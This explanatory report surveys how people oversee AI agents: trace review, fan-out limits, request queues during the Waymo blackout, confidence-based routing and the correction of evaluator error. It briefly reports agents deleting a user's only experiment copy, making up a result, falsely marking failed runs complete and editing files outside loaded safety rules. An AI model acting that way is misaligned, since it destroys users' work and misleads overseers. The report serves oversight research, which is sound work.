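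For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the relevant steps. Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary display and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

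When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside requirements the agent reported meeting may have reassured people, even when those reports were wrong.

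Written explanations have a similar weakness. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, adding an AI-written comment to each statement did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Poor comments made them less accurate and more confident.

Prompts that make people think before they accept an answer, known as cognitive forcing functions, have better support, although the evidence comes from simpler tasks involving single suggestions rather than long agent runs. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these prompts reduced overreliance on AI. The prompts also made the system less pleasant to use, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past a prompt.

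Seeded faults, which are errors an organisation plants to see whether a reviewer catches them, are promising but less well tested. Mitchell and colleagues propose using them to detect failing attention, so that a missed fault could trigger a break or more training, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants learned between rounds which planted defects they had missed. They recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second, although they did extra checks about equally often (92% and 91% of tasks). The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

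The refund desk could plant ten faulty traces among the 120 its manager reads each week. Reading them would take 50 minutes, and the manager would see a failure in about one trace in 12 instead of one in 191. The shop would also learn roughly how many failures the manager misses, but only of the kinds somebody thought to plant. For example, nobody would have planted the passport photographs unless they had already noticed that problem.

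### Missing a fault and missing a pattern

A reviewer is more likely to notice a fault that recurs across traces. If they have a 39% chance of noticing it in any one trace, and the traces are independent, they have a 92% chance of noticing it at least once in five. For the back-to-back classes, which only one person in 12 got right, the chance over five traces would be about 35%.

But the chances of missing a fault in each trace may be far from independent. Someone who tests a charging system only with cancelled charges will miss the ignored refund in the fifth trace for the same reason as in the first. In that case, a person who is bad at spotting a particular fault will also be bad at spotting the pattern, however many traces they read.

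Comparing traces can still reveal a pattern that no single trace makes obvious. Two of the planted defects had nearly the same cause. The code for machine readings and the code for the waiting list both kept the first entry in the list instead of comparing the times. Someone who compared the two defects might have suspected that the agent tended to rely on list order. The researchers tracked how participants dealt with each defect, but they don't report whether anyone connected the two.

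The biology laboratory had a fault that would be hard to see in one run and could recur in many. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the agent's work by plotting the positions of a fly's front legs, which should move in alternation. This quickly revealed some errors. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moved data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. Ryo's contribution was knowing to look for this error, which a script could then check for in every run.

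In a study closer to pattern review, Yan reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about three coding agents. None of the people who reported them described noticing a problem before the agent acted, and in 16 cases they noticed only after the agent had done damage. These counts don't give a detection rate, because people who stop an agent in time have less reason to report it.

When Yan compared the reports, however, 17 of the 30 incidents had a similar explanation. A safeguard worked as built, but the user couldn't see which actions it covered. In one case, an agent loaded a user's safety rules only when it opened a file with one tool. It edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. The user saw this as a single failure, but the comparison showed Yan a design problem that affected several products. Yan made the final decisions about the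 categories, but an AI assistant had proposed some of them, so the finding wasn't entirely the work of a human reader.

Yan's study and the coffee company's review show that people can find patterns by reading across cases, but neither shows how many patterns they missed. None of the experiments described here planted one cause across many runs and measured how many reviewers identified it. The refund desk could try this on a small scale by adding 20 wrongful refusals that all count from the order date to the cases the manager reads in a month. It could then check whether the manager reports 20 separate mistakes, one misread policy or nothing.

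## How many agents can one person watch?

Most of the reviewers in those studies dealt with one finished piece of work at a time. When a manager supervises agents while they are running, several may need attention at once. Robotics and drone researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years and have a formula for the largest number one person can handle.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can control at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

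fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent can run for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of its manager's time. During those 20 minutes the manager can deal with 20/4, or five, other agents, for a total of six.

Six agents is an upper bound. The first agent needs attention again as soon as the manager finishes with the sixth, so the manager is busy for the whole 24-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep this manager busy for 16 of the 24 minutes (67%) and five for 20 minutes (83%), so four is a more realistic limit. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

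The formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If one of the six agents could run alone for only 10 minutes, the team would fail this test, because the other five need a total of 20 minutes of the person's time.

Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A manager with higher standards has to return to each agent sooner, and so can supervise fewer agents. If a company says one employee supervises 30 agents, that tells us little unless the company also says how good the work has to be.

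An early experiment shows how much the number can vary. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots and asked them to find ten targets in a maze as fast as they could. Each competition had eight participants and cash prizes for the fastest. The table gives the average number of robots participants kept moving.

| Type of robot | Dense maze | Sparser maze | Dense maze, lower-resolution screen |
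|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better robots and an easier maze both raised the number of robots one person could watch, while a display that forced people to scroll lowered it. Likewise, a figure for AI agents doing one kind of work can't be assumed to apply to another. An agent that needs no help with routine refunds might need it constantly with disputed ones.

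### Why waiting and switching lower the number

The basic formula treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood suggest interaction time has at least four parts: checking all the robots to decide which one needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as the number of robots grows. A manager who returns to an AI agent after 20 minutes may have to reread part of its trace before answering its question. If that adds 2 minutes to each visit, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3.

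Agents also lose time while they wait for the person. Cummings and Mitchell add this to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits an average of 4 minutes for attention, the result is 20/8 + 1, or 3.5. An agent may wait because the manager is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones. The drones flew planned missions on their own, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four versions of the display. The simplest was a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

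Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop for the most automated version. With only three people per display, the exact percentages aren't reliable, but noticing a problem plausibly takes longer than solving it.

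One display tried to help its users by highlighting busy periods in the schedule and recommending changes. The users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones needing immediate help. A manager's dashboard could be similarly distracting if it keeps offering interesting suggestions while an agent is stuck.

People may also misjudge how long they can leave an agent alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can actually run by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the new model predicts a larger shortfall the further the operator's estimate is from the truth. If the manager in the example checked each agent every 5 minutes, although it could run for 20, the basic formula would give 5/4 + 1, or just over two agents. A manager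 who waited an hour could take on many more agents, but each would spend most of that hour doing poor work or nothing.

A sudden change in the number of agents can also make them harder to watch. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, people were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. Smaller changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but after small decreases people tended to report a higher workload than the new number would normally produce.

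Spotting a missing dot in a seven-second clip is very different from managing agents, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. They also say the limit depends too much on the task and the interface for anyone to set a universal number.

### What happens when requests form a queue

Many organisations have each agent ask for help when needed, so that no one has to watch it constantly. One person can then be responsible for far more agents. The limit depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes to answer.

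Suppose 70 staff support 3,000 driverless vehicles and each takes one minute to answer a request. They can answer 70 × 60, or 4,200, requests an hour. If each vehicle sends one request an hour, the staff are busy 71% of the time (3,000/4,200), and requests rarely wait. If each vehicle sends two, 6,000 requests arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour.

The backlog eventually levels off, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If vehicles drive for 30 minutes between requests, this happens when about 900 of the 3,000 are stopped and waiting, with the staff constantly busy.

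A single manager runs into trouble sooner than a large team, because there is nobody else to take the next question when several arrive together. If questions come at random and the time needed to answer them varies widely, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = average answering time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

Suppose the refund desk is open 40 hours a week and so handles 250 requests an hour. One manager's only job is to answer the agents' questions, which take 4 minutes each. If 4.2% of refunds raise a question, the manager is busy 70% of the time and an agent waits about 9 minutes for an answer. A slightly harder week would be enough to raise the rate to 5.4%, and the manager would then be busy 90% of the time and the wait would be 36 minutes.

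The manager would feel pressure to answer faster and could think less about each question to keep up. The formula would then show a shorter queue, but it does not account for whether the answers are right.

### The Waymo outage

These calculations assume that requests are independent. With 3,000 vehicles each sending about one request an hour, chance alone would typically move the hourly total by only about 55 either way (one standard deviation). The staff can handle 4,200 requests an hour, which is about 22 standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would practically never overload them. A company that planned only for this kind of variation would conclude that it had plenty of staff.

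On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, described the effect on its service in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

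Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the vehicles handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number, and the assistants took longer to respond. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a response, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park its vehicles or call them back to the depot.

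Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says that the vehicle drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. It knows of two cases in which first responders moved a vehicle.

Waymo says the 1,593 stops also include ones caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary road conditions, so the total isn't a count of vehicles stuck at dark traffic lights. It adds that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the vehicle needed help. The company has an interest in making this point, but it is a fair one. Its account of the outage doesn't give the number of requests or assistants on duty, so we can't calculate how far demand exceeded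 capacity.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Assistants answer requests and don't monitor vehicles continuously, so the ratio doesn't mean that each one watched 43 vehicles. The vehicle can also reject their advice.

The request rates in the example above are invented because the real ones are secret. Seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to tell a US senator how often their assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also describes a federal investigation into a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Adding staff would shorten the queue of requests but would not prevent that kind of mistake.

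A single problem can make many agents ask for help at once, so the number of agents one person can support on a normal day is a poor guide to how many they can support on a bad one. If the courier's tracking system failed, the refund desk's 100 agents might all ask the manager how to confirm a delivery date. Answering them separately, at 4 minutes each, would take nearly seven hours.

A sudden rise in similar requests is also a sign of a systemic failure, and it is easy to see if somebody counts the requests. A manager who handles each one separately may take a while to realise that they are all the same. Once the cause is known, one instruction to every agent could replace the 100 answers.

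Waymo's remedies work in much the same way. The company added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. It can also now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context, so they send fewer requests. Software detects the pattern, so people don't have to notice it while working through a queue. But somebody still has to decide whether to suspend the service, and in December that decision came almost an hour after the surge began.

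### How people supervise a coding agent

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how people supervise an agent when they can choose the method. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can also approve all actions automatically and interrupt the agent if they see something wrong.

Anthropic found in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

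Anthropic interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible way to save attention. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

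There are other possible explanations. Someone who no longer approves each step can stop a bad one only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if they paid less attention than before. People who dislike working this way may also give up before their 750th session, leaving a group that was always more comfortable with it. The data also don't include mistakes that users failed to interrupt, so a rate of 9% could reflect good or poor supervision.

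Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps someone supervising several agents, since they don't have to notice every problem themselves, but harder work also gives them more questions to answer. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

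Users who are asked to approve every action can get into the habit of approving without much thought, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an alternative in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts. This replaces dozens of decisions with one, which would raise the fan-out considerably. But the agent may still depart from a sound plan. Anthropic adds that work becomes harder to follow when an agent hands parts of it to other agents running in parallel.

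Evidence about the mental strain of supervising many agents is more limited. *From One to Many* (2024), a laboratory study of people interacting with groups of robots, found that emotional arousal rose with the number of active robots and the length of the session. It suggests reducing the number of robots over time to balance the demands on the operator. But arousal isn't the same as fatigue, and a laboratory session is much shorter than a working week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure doesn't separate supervision from other work or show how many agents people run at once.

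### Sending people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases an agent is likely to have got wrong. How much time this saves depends on how well the agent's stated confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 medical record audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence was above a threshold, the verdict stood, and otherwise the case would go to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with a statistical margin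 for chance.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Yet humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to reach the target, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher score about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4. Random scores would give 50%.

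The calculation combines the two groups of cases:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

This gives 85.6% for Sonnet 5 (0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9) and 82.8% for GPT-5.4 (0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.9). Sonnet 5 did slightly better with a quarter less human work.

If the same percentages held at the refund desk, reviewing 29.6% of the 10,000 weekly runs at 5 minutes each would take about 247 hours, or just over six full-time people. Reviewing 39.2% would take about 327 hours, or just over eight people. A company that compared the two systems on accuracy alone would see almost no difference and might choose the one that requires paying two more reviewers.

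Chatrath and colleagues assumed the 0.9 in the calculation, which represents reviewers being right 90% of the time. No human reviewed these cases for the study. They calculate that GPT-5.4 would still pass if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. Given how often people missed faults in the experiments described earlier, an organisation should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such a figure, particularly since reviewers will tend to receive the difficult cases.

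A target of 76% is also low for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, which removes most of the benefit of using an agent. This is partly because reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time, and a process that relies on them can't do much better than that.

Comparisons at a single target can also mislead. Some systems used only a few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold could send many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax M3 (61.9% and 33.9%) because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. Yet the two were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence scores were better at identifying mistakes.

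### Failures that never reach the queue

A manager who relies on agents' requests for help or low confidence scores will miss the errors that agents make with high confidence. About 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's threshold let through without review were wrong, compared with about 22% for GPT-5.4.

A live supervisor may also see trouble late. In the 95 failed runs by teams of agents that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came after another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, so an attentive reader might have caught it in time. But an agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31%, so a manager who waited for an alert would have received none in most of the runs. These percentages may not apply to agents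 in general, because the sample included only failed runs by teams of agents and an AI model identified the faults.

At the refund desk, agents that count 30 days from the order date have no reason to ask the manager about that rule. They would refuse customers quickly and confidently, and the manager's queue would be short. By the fan-out formula, these agents would look easy to supervise, because they could run all week without appearing to need help.

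## How much must a person read to find a pattern, and can models help?

A manager can still find those confident refusals afterwards by reading a sample of finished runs, if the sample includes some. The chance that it does depends on how common the failure is and how the manager chooses which runs to read.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a failure affects a share p of runs. A run picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

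chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The table applies this to the refund desk, where the manager reads 120 runs a week.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it at least once in 120 runs | Chance of seeing it at least three times | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 94% | 59 |
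| 1% | 70% | 12% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 11% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 5% of the desk's runs contain a failure, so the manager will see several in most weeks. But one cause might account for only a fifth of them, or 100 of the 10,000 runs. In a week, the manager would probably see that failure at least once but would have only a 12% chance of seeing it three or more times, and a single case is easy to mistake for a one-off. If a failure affects only ten runs a week, the manager would have to read 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take about 25 weeks.

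Finding no failures is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. After reading 120 runs without seeing a particular failure, the manager can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 2.5% of runs, which could still mean nearly 250 runs a week.

This assumes that the manager recognises every failure they read. If they recognise only a share d, p in the formula becomes d × p. At 39%, the rate at which people fixed silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, the weekly chance of noticing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs drops from 70% to 37%, and a 95% chance requires reading 767 runs instead of 299. These figures are still too optimistic if the manager misses the same fault for the same reason every time. A manager who also counts the 30 days from the order date won't notice a wrongful refusal, however many traces they read.

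Five minutes per trace may be optimistic too. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts took 30 to 40 minutes per trace to mark every error in a set of agent traces. Marking every error is more thorough than ordinary reading, and some of those traces were extremely long. But at 35 minutes each, the refund manager would read 17 traces a week and have a 16% chance of seeing the 1% failure.

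### Reading where failures cluster

The manager is much more likely to find a pattern by knowing where to look. Suppose all 100 failures fall within one group of 500 runs, a fifth of the group. Reading 20 runs from that group gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure and a 79% chance of finding three or more. Reading 20 runs from the whole week's work gives an 18% chance of finding at least one.

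Agents that count from the order date make mistakes mainly when a parcel arrives late, so refusals on slow deliveries could well be such a group. But the manager has to suspect that group first. If they divided the week's work into 20 groups of 500 and read six runs from each, their chance of finding the failure would be 74%, hardly better than the 70% from a random sample. To do much better, the manager needs a clue about which group to read, such as a few similar complaints or a recent change to the agents' instructions.

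Sorting the refund desk's traces by agent would probably reveal less than sorting them by type of request, because its 100 agents are copies of one model with the same instructions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared failures across 22 agent configurations and found that related configurations had more failures in common.

### Why the sample has to include passed runs

The runs that the evaluator failed are already labelled. They contain many real failures, so reading them is an efficient way to find patterns among the failures that the evaluator recognises. But reading them cannot expose a shared error, because the evaluator passed the runs that contain it.

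*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. This sample could show how often the benchmarks had rejected good work but, as the researchers point out, not how often they had accepted bad work.

Runs that pass a benchmark can hide serious harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved because the agent had built the project. In another run scored as solved, the agent had made up a result instead of calculating it.

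Most failures may raise no alarm. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested teams of agents, found that about 75% of failures triggered no system error. The teams produced plausible but unusable answers, and the problem showed only when someone inspected the output.

Randomly auditing passed runs is the direct remedy, but it is slow. Suppose the refund desk's evaluator also wrongly fails 190 good runs a week. It then passes 9,360 runs, including 50 failures, rather than the 9,550 in the earlier example. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures, the manager would have to read 560 passed runs, which would take nearly five weeks. Reading 120 runs, one week's work, gives a 47% chance.

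A manager has to choose runs at random because any other rule may have a blind spot. For example, a manager who picks the longest traces will miss failures in short ones, such as a quick and confident refusal.

### Correcting the evaluator's failure rate

Human grades can also correct the evaluator's reported failure rate. An evaluator makes two kinds of mistake. It passes some bad runs, and it fails some good ones, which are false alarms. The rate it reports is therefore a mixture:

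reported failure rate = catch rate × true failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true failure rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true failure rate = (reported failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model evaluators.

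Suppose the refund manager grades 100 runs that contain failures and 100 that don't, then checks the evaluator's verdicts on them. The evaluator caught 90 of the failures and wrongly failed 2 of the good runs. This week it reports a failure rate of 6.4%. The corrected rate is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 5%. The evaluator overstated the number of failures even though it missed a tenth of them, because good runs are so much more common that a 2% false-alarm rate produces 190 false alarms a week, compared with 50 missed failures.

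The corrected figure has a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues' formula puts the true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7.6%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the good runs, since 2 false alarms in 100 could easily have been none or five. If the manager graded 500 good runs and found 10 false alarms, the range would shrink to between 3.3% and 6.4%, but this would take another 33 hours of reading. Lee and colleagues recommend grading a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of run to grade more of.

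The manager also has to find 100 failures, and can't take them from the runs the evaluator marked as failures, because the evaluator's catch rate on those would be 100% by definition. A random sample would need about 2,000 runs to contain 100 failures. Planting faults would be quicker, but the evaluator may be better or worse at catching them than at catching real ones.

### When the evaluator is better at some runs than others

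The correction also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rate on the runs the manager graded as on the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it doesn't. One evaluator graded two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, where 0 would be no better than guessing. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies every other error. When Fiedler used one correction for both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A team that switches its agents to a new model should measure the evaluator's errors again.

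The length of a run may also affect how well evaluators recognise success. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three evaluators that graded web agents. They recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but a correction based on short runs would have failed on the long ones.

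Their solution is to have people audit a random share of all runs, then scale up the differences between their verdicts and the evaluator's. Suppose the refund desk's evaluator reports 640 failures in a week and people check 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, chosen at random. On average they would find 5 missed failures and 19 false alarms. Each audited run represents ten, so the estimated number of actual failures is 640 + 10 × (5 − 19), or 500. The method works whatever kinds of run the evaluator gets wrong, because the audited runs are chosen at random.

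Ameur and colleagues used a partly simulated benchmark of four agents to compare random audits with a single correction applied to all four. With the single correction, the average error was as much as 24.5 percentage points for one agent, and the four were never ranked correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points, although individual estimates still varied by around 2 points.

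Those audits covered 10% to 12% of runs. At the refund desk, 10% would be 1,000 runs a week, which would take 83 hours to read. If the manager audits only 120, each represents about 83 runs, so finding one more missed failure would raise the week's estimate of missed failures by about 83. The manager would need to combine several weeks of audits to get a useful estimate.

Checking the results too often creates a different problem, because a manager who looks every day and stops auditing once the numbers seem good is likely to stop when chance has made them look better than they should. One of Ameur and colleagues' simulations recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, and all of the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of cases. The researchers give a method that stays valid however often anyone checks, but its intervals are wider.

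Other recent methods try to get more out of a few human grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the grades to set a plausible range for the evaluator's error rates and rules out estimates outside it. This can introduce a small bias but reduces noise. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when it handled the evaluator's confident and doubtful verdicts separately. This improvement is useful, but the method still needs human grades.

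These methods all estimate how many failures the evaluator gets wrong. Someone still has to read the five missed failures the audit found to learn what they have in common.

### Can a model find the mistake in a trace?

Researchers test whether models can find errors by using traces in which people have already marked them, and results from 2025 were poor. *TRAIL* contains 148 traces with 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on information-search tasks and 5% on software tasks for naming both the place and the type of error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures by teams of agents. Its best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. People also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures and were initially unsure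 about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best scores were 27% on software runs and 32% on computer-use runs, although two human annotators agreed well on its location (a kappa of 0.73). After the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on annotated runs, it beat all six, so the skill seems to depend more on training than on size.

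How a model reads the trace also makes a large difference. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each step of the *TRAIL* traces separately and also assess the whole run. Human annotators had marked 82% of the places it flagged on the search tasks and 86% on the software tasks. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 29% and 7%. Checking each step had a similar benefit in Mohammadi's simulated support desk.

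These percentages cover only the places the model flagged, so they don't show how many errors it missed. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) does measure misses. A model that read whole traces caught 55% of failed runs, and adding notes on each step raised this to 72%. Human experts agreed with 88.5% of the places the model flagged but with only 64.3% of its explanations. The low agreement on explanations is a serious weakness for pattern review, because two failures can happen at the same step for different reasons.

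Atla and Deepchecks, Madvil's employer, both develop evaluation tools, so they have an interest in good results. The comparison between two ways of using the same model is still informative.

### From single mistakes to recurring ones

The simplest way to find patterns is to give every failure a label from a fixed list and count the labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. OpenAI's o1 used the list to label 1,242 traces, and its agreement with human experts was good (a kappa of 0.77).

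Models are much less reliable with detailed labels. When Rahman and colleagues had two models sort mistakes, the kappa between them was 0.66 for ten broad families but 0.30 for the 88 finer categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found that models were weakest on fine-grained labels. Atla's human annotators had similar trouble, agreeing closely on where errors were (an alpha of 0.87) but hardly at all on their type (0.09).

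Some of the models' low scores may reflect faults in the human labels. Madvil and colleagues found a *TRAIL* trace in which an agent made the same malformed request several times. The annotators had blamed the tool in some steps and the model in others.

A fixed list also can't include a failure that nobody has thought of, such as the passport photographs. Atla instead has a model write a description of each error, groups similar descriptions by a statistical method, and then names each group. The resulting patterns scored 87.5% for specificity, compared with 54.7% when a model grouped a large batch of descriptions at once. The model's grouping might produce "inappropriate handoffs", for example, while Atla's method might produce "handoff to an agent that doesn't exist", which an engineer could fix. However, the scores came from another model, which Atla had tuned on a small set of human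 judgements.

It is harder to show that such groups match what experts would find. In *Agentic CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026) describe an IBM tool that groups an evaluator's comments into recurring issues. They compared these issues with the human labels in *TRAIL* using an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. The best version of the tool scored 0.50, while always guessing four common categories scored 0.46. When every category counted equally, the scores were 0.46 and 0.20, so the tool's advantage was mostly in the less common errors.

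The choice of evaluator also changed the diagnosis. In Yehudai and colleagues' tests, one model tended to report general inefficiency, such as redundant searches, while another more often reported faulty logic or missing checks, even for the same agent behaviour. A manager who read only one report could set quite different priorities from one who read only the other.

### Do automated reports help engineers?

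Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system from the company Scale AI that searches a whole collection of traces. It works in three steps:

1. AI agents called scouts read a small sample of traces and propose possible patterns.
2. Other agents, called investigators, each take one proposed pattern and test it against every trace.
3. A coordinating agent decides whether more work is needed and writes a report of the confirmed patterns, with counts and examples.

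This is close to what a good manager would do, but a manager could rarely carry out the second step. An average analysis in two of the test collections cost about $44 and took 48 minutes. On a third, with much longer traces, the cost reached about $174.

In a shorter account with the same title, Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) give examples of what the system found. In 17 runs, agents working on spreadsheets tried the same setting to fix a problem, and it never worked. Any one attempt would have looked reasonable to a reader. In another collection, agents marked 50 of 51 failed runs as complete, usually because they had checked that their commands went through but not that the task was done.

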